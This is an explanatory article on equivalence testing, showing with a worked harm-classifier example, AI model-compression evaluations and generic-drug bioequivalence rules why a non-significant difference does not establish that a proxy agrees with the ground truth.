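# Equivalence testing for safety proxies: how to show that a stand-in measure agrees with the truth

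## Why finding no difference proves nothing, and how an equivalence test works

A safety proxy is a measurement that people use in place of the outcome they care about, because the outcome is slow, costly or dangerous to observe. Doctors judge a diabetes drug by blood sugar long before they can count heart attacks. A finger clip estimates blood oxygen without a blood sample. Companies that run chatbots use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag harmful conversations, since no panel of experts could read them all. What a proxy replaces is called the ground truth. In these examples, it is the heart attacks, the laboratory's blood analysis and the experts' verdict. The ground truth often contains errors, but it is the best reference available.

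Finding no significant difference between a proxy and the ground truth on a sample is weak evidence that the two agree closely enough, and sometimes no evidence at all. People often use this result to justify a proxy anyway. Equivalence testing, which statisticians developed for the approval of generic drugs, requires the analyst to state in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and then to show that the true difference is smaller.

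### A difference test on 400 transcripts

An invented example illustrates the whole method. A company draws 400 chatbot transcripts at random. A panel of experts and the company's classifier each label every transcript as harmful or harmless.

| | Experts flag | Experts do not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Classifier does not flag | 24 | 328 | 352 |
| Total | 56 | 344 | 400 |

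The classifier flagged 12.0% of the transcripts and the experts flagged 14.0%, so the classifier's rate is 2.0 percentage points lower in this sample. The company wants to know the true difference, meaning the difference if both had labelled all of the chatbot's traffic. A sample of 400 transcripts gives only a rough estimate of that.

An ordinary significance test, or difference test, starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst assumes for the sake of argument and tries to discredit with data. Here the null hypothesis is that the two true flag rates are equal. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from equality as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the analyst calls a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis.

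The standard difference test for paired yes-or-no labels is McNemar's. It uses only the 40 transcripts on which the classifier and the experts disagree, because the 360 on which they agree add equally to both rates. The experts alone flagged 24 of the 40, and the classifier alone flagged 16. If the true rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (24 − 16)² / 40 = 1.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. (The exact binomial version gives 0.27.) Equal rates would produce a split at least this uneven more than a fifth of the time, so the difference is not significant.

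A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the classifier agrees with the experts. A difference test can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a difference that does not exist. A type II error is failing to reject a false one, which means missing a real difference. The 0.05 threshold holds the rate of type I errors at 5% but does not limit type II errors, which are the ones that matter to someone about to rely on the classifier. In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) explains that a p-value above the threshold means only that the data are not surprising if the null hypothesis is true, and that the test may have lacked the power to detect a real effect.

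### The same difference in 50 transcripts and in 40,000

Suppose the experts had read only 50 transcripts and the counts had shrunk in proportion, with 4 flagged by both, 2 by the classifier alone, 3 by the experts alone and 41 by neither. The difference would still be −2.0 points, but the p-value would rise to about 0.65. With 40,000 transcripts in the same proportions, the p-value would fall to about 10⁻³⁶, although the difference would be the same and the classifier no better or worse. At these proportions, McNemar's statistic is 0.004 times the number of transcripts, so the result becomes significant at about 960 transcripts.

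So the result depends mostly on the sample size, which favours whoever tests least. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues, 2012) points out that cutting the number of participants in a medical trial makes an insignificant result much more likely without making the groups more equal. In the 50-transcript study, a significant difference is almost impossible to find. Suppose all five disagreements had been harms that the experts flagged and the classifier missed, so that the classifier caught only 4 of 9. The exact coin-toss calculation gives p = 0.0625, which is still not significant.

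Real data sets that look large can have the same weakness when the outcome is rare. In *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Av‐Gay, Parajulee and colleagues (2024) compared the safety of small rural hospitals in British Columbia with that of the larger hospitals they refer patients to. They had records of 7,460 hernia repairs in the lowest-risk patients, with adverse events in 1.2% of those at rural hospitals and 1.7% of those at the larger ones. When they simulated a difference test with these as the true rates, it detected the difference in about 14% to 17% of runs, depending on the regression method. They estimated that reliable detection would take about 35,600 operations. The available records would therefore probably have given a non-significant result whether or not the hospitals differed.

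Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because an effect far too small to matter still comes out as significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, so it replaced the difference test with an equivalence test.

A difference test also puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the proxy. They must collect enough data to show that it disagrees with the truth, because inconclusive evidence counts in its favour. This is reasonable when the aim is to detect a problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to detect whether a language model has lost accuracy after engineers altered it to make it cheaper to run, and a significant result is good evidence that it has. But a non-significant result does not show that the model has kept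 its accuracy.

### How often researchers make the mistake

Greene and colleagues (2000), in *Claims of equivalence in medical research*, searched medical journals from 1992 to 1996 and found 88 original reports whose main claim was that two treatments or procedures were equivalent. In 67% of them, the researchers declared equivalence because a test for superiority had found no significant difference, the same inference as in the example of the 400 transcripts. Another 10% did not evaluate the claim statistically. Only 23% set a boundary for what would count as equivalent and confirmed equivalence with a suitable test. A quarter of the reports had 20 patients or fewer in each group, and only a third of the research teams had calculated in advance how many patients they needed.

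The main conclusion of those papers was equivalence, so one might have expected more care than usual. The same error also occurs in studies labelled as non-inferiority studies, a design explained below that exists to avoid it. Kummervold and colleagues reviewed 16 telemedicine studies from 2008 to 2011 with that label. In seven, the researchers tested for a difference, found none and claimed non-inferiority.

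The habit is at least as common outside medicine. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding interpret it as showing no effect. That estimate includes soft wordings such as "the groups were similar"; for explicit claims about the population at large, it is 54% to 62%. Only 4% to 8% of articles raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. Murphy and colleagues detected no significant change between the three years, but this does not show that the rate stayed the same. In economics, *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reports that over 72% of abstracts in top journals that present a statistically insignificant finding describe it as the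 absence of any meaningful relationship.

### The two one-sided tests

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, because that would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, points out. A finite sample can show that the difference is smaller than a stated amount. So before seeing the data, the analyst sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be acceptable. Suppose the company chooses 5 percentage points in either direction.

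The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, then reverses the roles of the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the proxy is unacceptable, and it has two parts:

- the classifier's true flag rate is at least 5 points too low (true difference ≤ −5);
- the classifier's true flag rate is at least 5 points too high (true difference ≥ +5).

The analyst tests each part separately and concludes equivalence only after rejecting both. What remains is a true difference somewhere between −5 and +5.

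Both tests need a standard error, which measures how far the difference in a sample typically is from the true difference by chance. For paired labels, it depends on how often the two raters disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, approximates the standard deviation per item as the square root of the disagreement rate. Here the raters disagree on 40 of 400 transcripts, or 10%. The square root of 0.10 is 0.316, and dividing by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points.

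Each test statistic is the distance from the observed difference to one edge of the margin, in standard errors:

- against "too low": (−2.0 + 5.0) / 1.58 = 1.90, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.03;
- against "too high": (−2.0 − 5.0) / 1.58 = −4.43, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.000005.

The overall p-value is the larger of the two, because if that one is below 0.05, the other must be too. The classifier passes at ±5 with p of about 0.03. If the company had chosen a margin of ±3, the classifier would have failed, because the test against "too low" would have given (−2.0 + 3.0) / 1.58 = 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.26. Failing would mean that the 400 transcripts can't rule out an error of more than 3 points, but it wouldn't show that the error is that large.

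In an equivalence test, a type I error means certifying a proxy whose true error is at or beyond the margin. This error endangers the people who depend on the proxy, and the 0.05 threshold limits its probability. A type II error means failing to certify a proxy that is good enough, and the test's power is the probability of avoiding that error. Low power puts whoever wants the certificate at a disadvantage, so they have a reason to collect more data.

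TOST can run two tests at 5% each without tightening the threshold because it requires both to succeed. Analysts normally tighten the threshold when any one of several tests would be enough, since each additional test is another chance of a fluke. Suppose the classifier's true rate is exactly 5 points too low. To certify it falsely, the analyst must reject both "too high", which is easy because it is false, and "too low", which is true and which a 5% test rejects at most 5% of the time. The two rejections cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which proposes TOST for comparing simulated survey answers with human ones, expresses this as P(A and B) ≤ P(A) ≤ α, where A and B are the two rejections and α is the threshold. The true difference cannot lie at both edges at once, so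 at most one of the two rejections can be an error.

### The interval rule

The analyst can make the same decision with a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. If many analysts each drew a fresh set of 400 transcripts and calculated this interval, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true difference. The analyst concludes equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For the classifier, the 90% interval runs from −4.6 to +0.6 points, which is inside a margin of ±5 but not ±3, in agreement with the p-values.

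The level is 90% because each end of the interval corresponds to one test and leaves out 5%. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the interval rule and the p-value rule "a single decision expressed two ways". This is true because the interval consists of the two one-sided bounds, but it is not true of every 90% interval. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn that assuming 5% equivalence tests generally match 90% intervals leads to incorrect statistical practice.

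Some guides, such as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), recommend a stricter 95% interval, which is equivalent to running each one-sided test at 2.5%. On the 400 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from −5.1 to +1.1, so the classifier narrowly fails with a margin of ±5. Neither level is wrong, but an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the result they want.

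Lakens works through a published case with two separate groups rather than paired labels. An earlier experiment had found that people who had just seen organic food judged moral transgressions much more harshly. In a replication with 95 people in the control group and 89 in the organic-food group, the average judgments were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of ±0.384 scale points, the two test statistics are 3.14 and −2.69, and the larger p-value is 0.004, so the replicators could rule out an effect as large as the margin in either direction. If they had reported only "no significant difference", the replication might simply have been too small to detect an effect.

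### Four possible verdicts

A difference test and an equivalence test address separate questions, so an analyst can run both, and Lakens lists the four combinations. The data may show equivalence without a significant difference, a significant difference without equivalence, both, or neither. The transcripts yield all four as the sample and the margin vary, with the proportions of the first table held fixed and the observed difference always −2.0 points:

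| Transcripts | McNemar p | 90% interval (points) | Margin ±5 | Margin ±3 | Margin ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 | −9.3 to +5.3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 400 | 0.21 | −4.6 to +0.6 | equivalent | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 0.00006 | −2.8 to −1.2 | both | both | different |
| 40,000 | about 10⁻³⁶ | −2.3 to −1.7 | both | both | different |

A classifier can differ significantly from the experts and still be equivalent to them. With 4,000 transcripts, the company can be confident that its classifier flags less often than the experts, and equally confident that the shortfall is under 3 points. If 3 points is tolerable, the difference is real but too small to matter.

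The row for 50 transcripts shows most clearly how the equivalence test differs from the difference test. Its interval is 14.6 points wide, so it cannot fit inside a band 10 points wide. A study that small had almost no chance of detecting a bad classifier with the difference test, and it has no chance of certifying one with the equivalence test. Tomek and colleagues give a similar example from physiology, in which the heart rates of two small groups differ with p = 0.28. A careless article would report that "heart rate did not differ", but TOST at ±3 beats per minute is inconclusive.

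Researchers may be tempted to describe inconclusive results too favourably. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, counts such "spin" among the particular dangers of these designs. One defence is to report the interval whatever the result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also reports the smallest margin at which the data would pass, which is 4.6 points for the 400 transcripts. This shows readers how tightly the data bound the difference, using a margin the researchers didn't choose. It does not establish whether 4.6 points is acceptable, so a certificate still requires someone to set the acceptable margin beforehand.

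### When one direction is enough

A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests in TOST, the one that guards against harm. Kummervold and colleagues write its null hypothesis for a new treatment as C − T ≥ M, meaning that the control's benefit C exceeds the new treatment's benefit T by at least the margin M. For the classifier, the null hypothesis is that the experts' flag rate exceeds the classifier's by 5 points or more. The analyst tests only whether the classifier's rate is too low, and passes the classifier if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −5. The lower end is −4.6, so the classifier is non-inferior at 5 points. The p-value is still about 0.03, because the classifier easily passed the test that was dropped. A one-sided test does help in planning a study, because it needs fewer observations for the same power.

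Whether a one-sided test is enough depends on what people do with the flags. If a flag only sends a transcript to a human reviewer, excess flags take up some of the reviewers' time, but missed flags let harm through unseen, so a non-inferiority test is sufficient. If a flag suspends the user's account, excess flags hurt people too. If the company publishes the classifier's flag rate as an estimate of how much harm its chatbot does, or uses it to choose between two chatbots, an error in either direction is misleading, so the test must be two-sided.

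Researchers have to choose the type of test before they see the data. Kummervold and colleagues warn against turning a superiority trial that found nothing into a non-inferiority trial afterwards. Axelsson describes another error, which builds up over a chain of comparisons. A company might certify a new classifier as equivalent to its old one, which it had earlier certified against experts. If each comparison allowed a difference of up to 5 points, the new classifier could pass and still be almost 10 points away from the experts.

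### What a pass depends on

TOST guards against too little data but not against a badly chosen margin. Suppose the chatbot is milder and the experts flag only 12 of 400 transcripts, or 3%. A classifier that never flags anything would differ from the experts by −3.0 points, with a 90% interval from about −4.4 to −1.6, so it would pass at ±5. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when a margin is so wide that a drug no better than a placebo could count as non-inferior. Axelsson describes a widespread guideline that limits the margin to half of the smallest benefit that earlier trials plausibly support for the standard treatment. By analogy, a margin for a harm classifier should be small compared with the rate of harm itself. In the original example, the 5-point margin is generous because it is more than a third of the experts' 14%.

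Researchers disagree about where margins may come from. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Kummervold and colleagues hold that the margin must be based on what matters to patients, not on sample size or the researchers' ability to measure. Lakens offers this as a way to get a field started, and it may do little harm for a theory about moral judgment. For a safety proxy, Lakens's approach would bring back the fault of the difference test, because the company could get an easier standard by testing less. At 80% power, 50 transcripts would justify a margin of about 13 points, nearly the experts' entire flag rate.

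The sample must also be able to expose a bad proxy, a property called assay sensitivity. If all 400 transcripts were small talk, the experts would flag none of them, and a broken classifier that never flags anything would agree with them as perfectly as a working one. Carelessness has a similar effect in clinical trials. Axelsson points out that poor delivery of the treatments hides true differences and biases the result towards equivalence, so investigators who hope to show equivalence may gain from sloppy work. In a superiority trial, sloppy work makes it harder for investigators to show the difference they hope to find.

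Finally, passing the test shows equivalence only for the quantity tested. Here that quantity is the overall flag rate, in which missed transcripts and wrongly flagged ones cancel out. The classifier can therefore pass even though it missed 24 of the 56 transcripts that the experts flagged.

### The case for equivalence tests in AI evaluation

Singh's argument that AI evaluation needs equivalence tests centres on this kind of cancellation. Singh writes about compression, in which engineers store a language model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often release compressed models with an assurance of "negligible degradation", citing a small difference in benchmark scores. Here the original model's behaviour is the ground truth, and the compressed model is the stand-in.

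In one of Singh's experiments, two methods of compressing the same model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The scores differed by only 0.58 points, but between the first method and the second, 9.12% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of benchmark scores between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models differed in which questions they answered correctly.

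Singh then applied both kinds of test to the 1,707 comparisons, each covering one compressed model on one benchmark task, with a margin of ±2 points. A difference test found significant changes in 390, and TOST showed equivalence in 121. For 1,207, or about 71%, neither test was conclusive. Someone who read every non-significant result as a pass would have declared "no change" in more than a thousand comparisons without enough evidence. These proportions do not describe compression in general, because the collection reflects what people chose to publish, much of it from hobbyists' compressions of 2023 models. Among newer releases from a single vendor, TOST showed equivalence in 17% of comparisons, against 5% of the older ones, but the inconclusive share was also higher, at 78%.

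Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and thinks several are very probably correct, but objects that readers have no standard to check them against. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same argument about evaluation in general. It also illustrates a drawback of the stricter method. It compared three pairs of measurement conditions on a benchmark of 198 difficult questions, using a margin fixed beforehand, and all three comparisons were inconclusive.

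Singh's planning formula calculates the number of items needed by squaring (1.645 + 0.842) × √(disagreement rate) / margin, where 1.645 stands for the 5% threshold and 0.842 for 80% power. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of items. The number also depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. The formula is right for a single one-sided test but too optimistic for a two-sided certificate. When the true difference is zero, chance can make either of the two tests fail, and the actual power at Singh's sample sizes is about 60%. Lakens's version allows for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises every count by nearly 40%. The correction affects only the planning figures, not Singh's verdicts on the 1,707 comparisons. For a classifier that disagrees with its experts on a tenth of transcripts and has no true difference in flag rate, 80%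 power at a margin of 5 points takes 248 transcripts for non-inferiority and 343 for equivalence. At 3 points, it takes 687 and 952. If the true difference is −2 points, it is only one point from the edge of a 3-point margin, and the company would need several thousand transcripts.

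## Generic drugs: the rule that produced the two one-sided tests

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. It contains the same dose of the same active ingredient, but its fillers, coating and manufacture may differ, so the tablet may release the ingredient faster, more slowly or less completely. Regulators usually ask the maker to show that the two products are bioequivalent, rather than to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to work. Two products are bioequivalent if the ingredient reaches the bloodstream to the same extent and at the same rate. The concentration of the drug in the blood is the proxy for its effect on patients, which is the ground truth.

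The standard study is a crossover. Each volunteer takes one product, waits until the body has cleared it, and then takes the other. Half start with the generic and half with the original. Staff draw blood repeatedly after each dose to trace the drug's concentration over time, and the analyst reduces each curve to two main numbers. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the peak concentration (Cmax) also reflects the speed of absorption. Because everyone takes both products, the large differences between people drop out of the comparison, leaving only the variation within a person from one dose to the next, so the studies can be small. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) states that most have fewer than 60 subjects. Studies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over 12 years had between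 12 and 170.

### The power approach

Until the late 1980s, analysts usually evaluated such a study with a difference test followed by a power check. They tested whether the two products' averages differed at the 0.05 level. If the difference was significant, the generic failed. If it was not, they estimated the test's power to detect a true difference as large as the equivalence margin. The generic passed if the estimated power was at least 80%.

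The safeguard fixes the most obvious fault of a bare difference test, since a study too small to detect anything now fails. But it relies on a plausible but faulty inference, that if a difference as large as the margin would probably have shown up and none did, the true difference must be smaller. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed what was wrong with this reasoning in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), which compared the study results that this method and TOST would each accept.

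Schuirmann's main example has a margin of ±20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, which is what a crossover with 12 volunteers provides. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information behind the estimate of variation. With so few, the cut-offs are stricter than in a large sample. The difference test uses 2.228 standard errors instead of 1.96, and each one-sided test uses 1.812 instead of 1.645.

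Suppose a study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6. The difference is 10 / 6 = 1.67 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant. The estimated power is at least 80% because the standard error is below the 6.44 limit, so the generic passes under the power approach. It fails under TOST because the difference is only (20 − 10) / 6 = 1.67 standard errors from the nearer edge of the margin, less than the required 1.812. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 20.9 units, which extends past the 20-unit margin.

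A second, more careful study finds the same difference of 10 units with a standard error of 2. The difference is 5 standard errors from zero, so the generic fails under the power approach. It is also 5 standard errors from the edge of the margin. The 90% interval runs from 6.4 to 13.6, well inside ±20, so the generic passes TOST. Under the power approach, a company could therefore lose its approval by measuring the same difference more precisely, a property Schuirmann calls illogical.

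The same cut-offs give the largest observed difference that each method accepts:

| Standard error (units) | Power approach accepts up to | TOST accepts up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | nothing | 5.5 |
| 12 | nothing | nothing |

As the study gets less precise, the allowance shrinks steadily under TOST, but under the power approach it grows until the standard error reaches 6.44 and then vanishes.

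### How often the power approach passed a bad copy

Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach falsely certifies equivalence. This error is most likely when the true difference lies exactly at the margin. Many users of the approach believed that the error rate was then 5%, because they ran the difference test at that level. Others believed it was 20%, the complement of the required 80% power. Both were wrong, because the rate depends on the precision of the study. With 10 degrees of freedom, it peaks at 6.0%, when the true standard error is about 6.3 units. The peak is 7.8% at 20 degrees of freedom, 9.6% at 40 and 11.9% at 100, and it approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase further.

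The limit of 0.20 comes from the 80% power requirement. In a very large study, the analyst knows the standard error almost exactly. If the power to detect a 20-unit difference is exactly 80%, the study meets the requirement but still misses such a difference one time in five. In a small study, the standard error is a rough estimate, so a borderline study often fails the power requirement by chance, and fewer bad copies pass.

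In very precise studies, the power approach almost never certifies a generic falsely, but it also fails good copies. With 40 degrees of freedom and a true standard error of 2.5 units, a generic that truly differs by 12 units, well within the margin, has almost no chance of passing, compared with about 93% under TOST. In imprecise studies, with a true standard error of 10 units, a perfect copy passes TOST a little less than a quarter of the time, which Schuirmann finds "a bit disappointing", but it practically never passes under the power approach.

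In some studies of moderate precision, the power approach is more likely than TOST to pass a good copy, but only where its false-certification rate exceeds 5%. Anyone willing to accept that higher rate could run TOST at the same rate and do at least as well. For example, where the power approach's false-certification rate peaks at 9.6%, TOST with each test at 9.5% is at least as likely to pass a good copy at every true difference inside the margin.

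Schuirmann also examined a rival test proposed by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson. TOST uses the larger of its two p-values, while their test uses the difference between them. Their test therefore passes equivalent generics more often, but it can also pass a generic when the study is inconclusive. If the p-values against "too low" and "too high" are 0.44 and 0.40, the data rule out neither, yet the difference is 0.04 and the generic passes. Schuirmann replied that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of establishing equivalence. In 1992, FDA guidance recommended the two one-sided tests for bioequivalence.

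### The 80–125% rule

Under the present rule, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must lie between 80% and 125%. For most drugs, both AUC and Cmax must pass. The analyst works with logarithms of the concentrations because, according to Schuirmann, the raw values often have a long tail of high readings, and the standard models of how the body handles drugs also support a logarithmic scale.

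The logarithm is also why the limits look lopsided. The older criterion was ±20%, or ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. On the log scale, those limits are −0.223 and +0.182, so a generic that was too strong would face a tighter limit than one that was too weak. Regulators kept the lower limit and raised the upper one to 1 / 0.80 = 1.25. The limits on the log scale became ±0.223, so the verdict is now the same whichever product the analyst calls the reference.

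The whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, so the observed ratio of generic to original has to be well inside them. The rule is therefore much stricter than people sometimes think when they take it to allow a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug than the original, or 25% more. In a study of 28 people whose concentrations typically vary by 25% from one dose to the next, the observed ratio has to lie between about 0.90 and 1.12. In the FDA studies that Shen and colleagues cite, generics differed from the original by an average of 3.56% in AUC and 4.35% in Cmax.

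The 20% figure began as a medical judgement at the FDA that, for most drugs, a smaller difference in blood concentration would not matter to patients. It did not come from an experiment, and it cannot be right for every drug. Doubling the dose of one medicine may barely change its effect, while a small increase in another may cause bleeding or seizures. The 80–125% rule is therefore a convention. Its advantage is that a company cannot negotiate its own margin after seeing its data. In his paper, Schuirmann takes the limits as given and writes that they should be set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!"

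### How many volunteers a study needs

In bioequivalence testing, the risks of the two possible errors are named after the people each error would harm. The consumer's risk is the probability of certifying a product that is not equivalent. The producer's risk is the probability that an equivalent product fails, which a company can reduce by recruiting more volunteers.

An approximate sample size follows from the distances involved. Let θ be the margin on the log scale, δ the true difference between the products, σ the within-person standard deviation and n the number of volunteers. In a crossover, the standard error of the observed difference is σ√(2/n). To pass, the observed difference must lie at least t₁ standard errors inside the nearer edge, where t₁ is the cut-off for a 5% one-sided test. The observed difference also varies by chance around the true one, and in 80% of studies it strays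 no more than t₂ standard errors towards that edge. For 80% power, the gap between the true difference and the edge must have room for both distances:

θ − |δ| ≥ (t₁ + t₂) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2σ²(t₁ + t₂)² / (θ − |δ|)²

For example, a drug might have a within-person variation of 25% and a generic whose true ratio to the original is 0.95. On the log scale, 25% variation corresponds to σ² = ln(1 + 0.25²) = 0.0606. The margin is ln(1.25) = 0.2231, and subtracting the true difference of 0.0513 leaves 0.1718. With 28 volunteers, and so 26 degrees of freedom, t₁ is 1.706 and t₂ is 0.856. The formula gives 2 × 0.0606 × 2.562² / 0.1718² = 26.9 volunteers, which is rounded up to 28, an even number, so that half can start with each product.

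The same formula shows how the number changes with the limits, the variation and the true ratio:

| Limits for the ratio | Within-person variation | True ratio | Volunteers for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–125% | 25% | 0.95 | 28 |
| 80–125% | 25% | 0.90 | 56 |
| 85–118% | 25% | 0.95 | 64 |
| 90–111% | 25% | 0.95 | 258 |
| 90–111% | 10% | 0.95 | 44 |
| 80–125% | 50% | 0.95 | 96 |

If the true ratio is 5% below 1, tightening the limits from 80–125% to 90–111% roughly halves the margin on the log scale but multiplies the number of volunteers needed by nine. That number depends on the gap between the true ratio and the nearest limit, and the 5% shortfall takes up less than a quarter of the wide margin but almost half of the narrow one. Tightening the margin can therefore greatly increase the sample needed to certify a proxy with a small but constant bias.

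The sample-size formula, like Singh's, gives too few volunteers when the true difference is close to zero. Shen and colleagues calculated the exact power to measure the error. For a drug with σ = 0.4 and a true log difference of 0.02, the approximation gives a power of 80% with 50 volunteers, but the exact power is 72%, and reaching 80% takes 60 volunteers.

### Limits that depend on the drug

Some drugs, such as the blood thinner warfarin, have a narrow therapeutic range, which means that the dose that works is close to the dose that harms. For these drugs, European guidance from 2010 tightens the limits for AUC to 90–111%. Studies remain affordable because these drugs usually vary little within a person, and at 10% variation the formula gives a sample size of 44 volunteers. The FDA's 2012 method for warfarin bases the limits on how much the original drug varies within a person. They are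 90–111% when the within-person standard deviation is 0.10 and widen as it rises, but never beyond 80–125%. The FDA also checks that the generic doesn't vary much more than the original from dose to dose.

Highly variable drugs, with a within-person variation of 30% or more, raise the opposite difficulty, because a good copy may need a hundred or more volunteers to pass at 80–125%. The argument for relaxing the limits is that patients already experience large swings from one dose of the original to the next, so a modest average difference between the products matters less to them. Under the FDA's scaled method, the margin on the log scale is 0.893 times the original's within-person standard deviation. At 50% variation, the limits become about 66–152%, but the observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%. The 2010 European guidance is stricter, allowing wider limits only for Cmax and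 none wider than about 70–143%.

A weakness of scaling is that the analyst estimates the variation from the same study that the generic has to pass, so late blood samples or careless laboratory work can inflate the estimate and widen the margin. Europe's cap and the FDA's condition on the observed ratio limit how much a company could gain from this.

### Equal on average, different for each patient

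The tests described so far assess average bioequivalence, which compares only the two products' means. Suppose half of all patients absorb 30% more of the drug from the generic than from the original, and the other half absorb about 23% less. These differences cancel on the log scale, so the average difference is zero. With 25% within-person variation, this generic would pass a 40-person study nearly nine times in ten, even though every patient who switched to it would absorb a noticeably different amount of the drug.

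In the 1990s, statisticians and FDA staff developed individual bioequivalence to catch such cases. Each volunteer takes both products twice, so the analyst can separate a lasting difference between the products in that person from ordinary variation between doses. The criterion adds the squared difference in means, the variance of the lasting personal differences, and any excess of the generic's within-person variance over the original's. This sum, divided by the original's within-person variance, must stay below a fixed limit.

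The FDA allowed this approach in guidance in 2001 and returned to average bioequivalence as the standard in 2003. The studies cost more, and there was little evidence that large individual differences were common in practice. Another drawback was that adding the terms together could let a generic with a lower variance than the original pass with a larger difference in means. The standard test therefore still shows equivalence for the average patient, and regulators assume that individual patients do not differ much from that average.

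### Matching the proxy and trusting the proxy

Approving a generic on blood concentrations requires two claims: that the products produce matching concentrations, and that matching concentrations produce matching effects. TOST tests only the first. The volunteers are usually healthy, so the study contains no treatment effect to compare. The FDA's vocabulary runs the two claims together. Its public list of approved drugs gives each generic a "therapeutic equivalence" code, which, as RAPS's *Therapeutic equivalence* explains, denotes bioequivalence to the original. (RAPS is a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.)

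For an ordinary generic, the second claim is easy to accept because the active molecule is identical and, once in the blood, acts the same way whichever tablet it came from. The claim requires only that equal amounts of the same substance have the same effect, not that blood concentration predicts benefit in general. The argument is weaker for creams, inhalers and drugs that act inside the gut, which may work before they reach the blood or without reaching it.

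It also weakens for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines such as antibodies. Living cells produce these large proteins, and no two manufacturers' versions are exactly alike. Biosimilar makers have therefore usually also run a comparative efficacy study, which tests in patients whether the copy works as well as the original. Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance for looser biosimilar testing requirements* gives the FDA's estimate that such a study takes one to three years and costs $24 million.

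In October 2025, the FDA proposed to drop many of these trials. Its draft *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025) would let a company rely on a laboratory comparison of the two proteins, a study of blood concentrations and an assessment of unwanted immune reactions. According to RAPS, both products must be highly purified proteins, made from clonal cell lines, that laboratories can characterise well. Scientists must generally understand how the original's measurable attributes relate to its clinical efficacy, and the laboratory comparison must be able to measure those attributes. A study of blood concentrations must also be possible. The efficacy condition requires that the proxy predict the effect, and companies would have to support this claim with existing knowledge of the drug because the new comparison cannot test it.

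The FDA's main reason is that laboratory comparison is "generally more sensitive" than a clinical trial, according to the draft quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (2025). Patients differ so much in how they respond that a trial may lack the assay sensitivity to detect a modest difference between two proteins, while a laboratory can measure the difference directly. Passing an efficacy trial may therefore be weak evidence of equivalence. But laboratory measurements do not show which differences matter to patients, and they can miss a difference in an attribute that nobody thought to measure. *The Tests They Are A-Changing* criticizes the draft for giving companies little help in judging when laboratory evidence will be enough.

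*Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises the 23 comments the FDA received. Biosimilar makers supported the plan and wanted it to become the default. PhRMA, which represents the makers of original drugs, wanted to keep the trials for newer and more complex products, such as antibodies that bind several targets, and for drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood. Both sides have money at stake, but PhRMA's argument about evidence is still fair, because experience with biosimilars comes mostly from well-understood antibodies and similar proteins. Even if efficacy trials rarely changed the verdict on those, they might still be needed for a new type of molecule.

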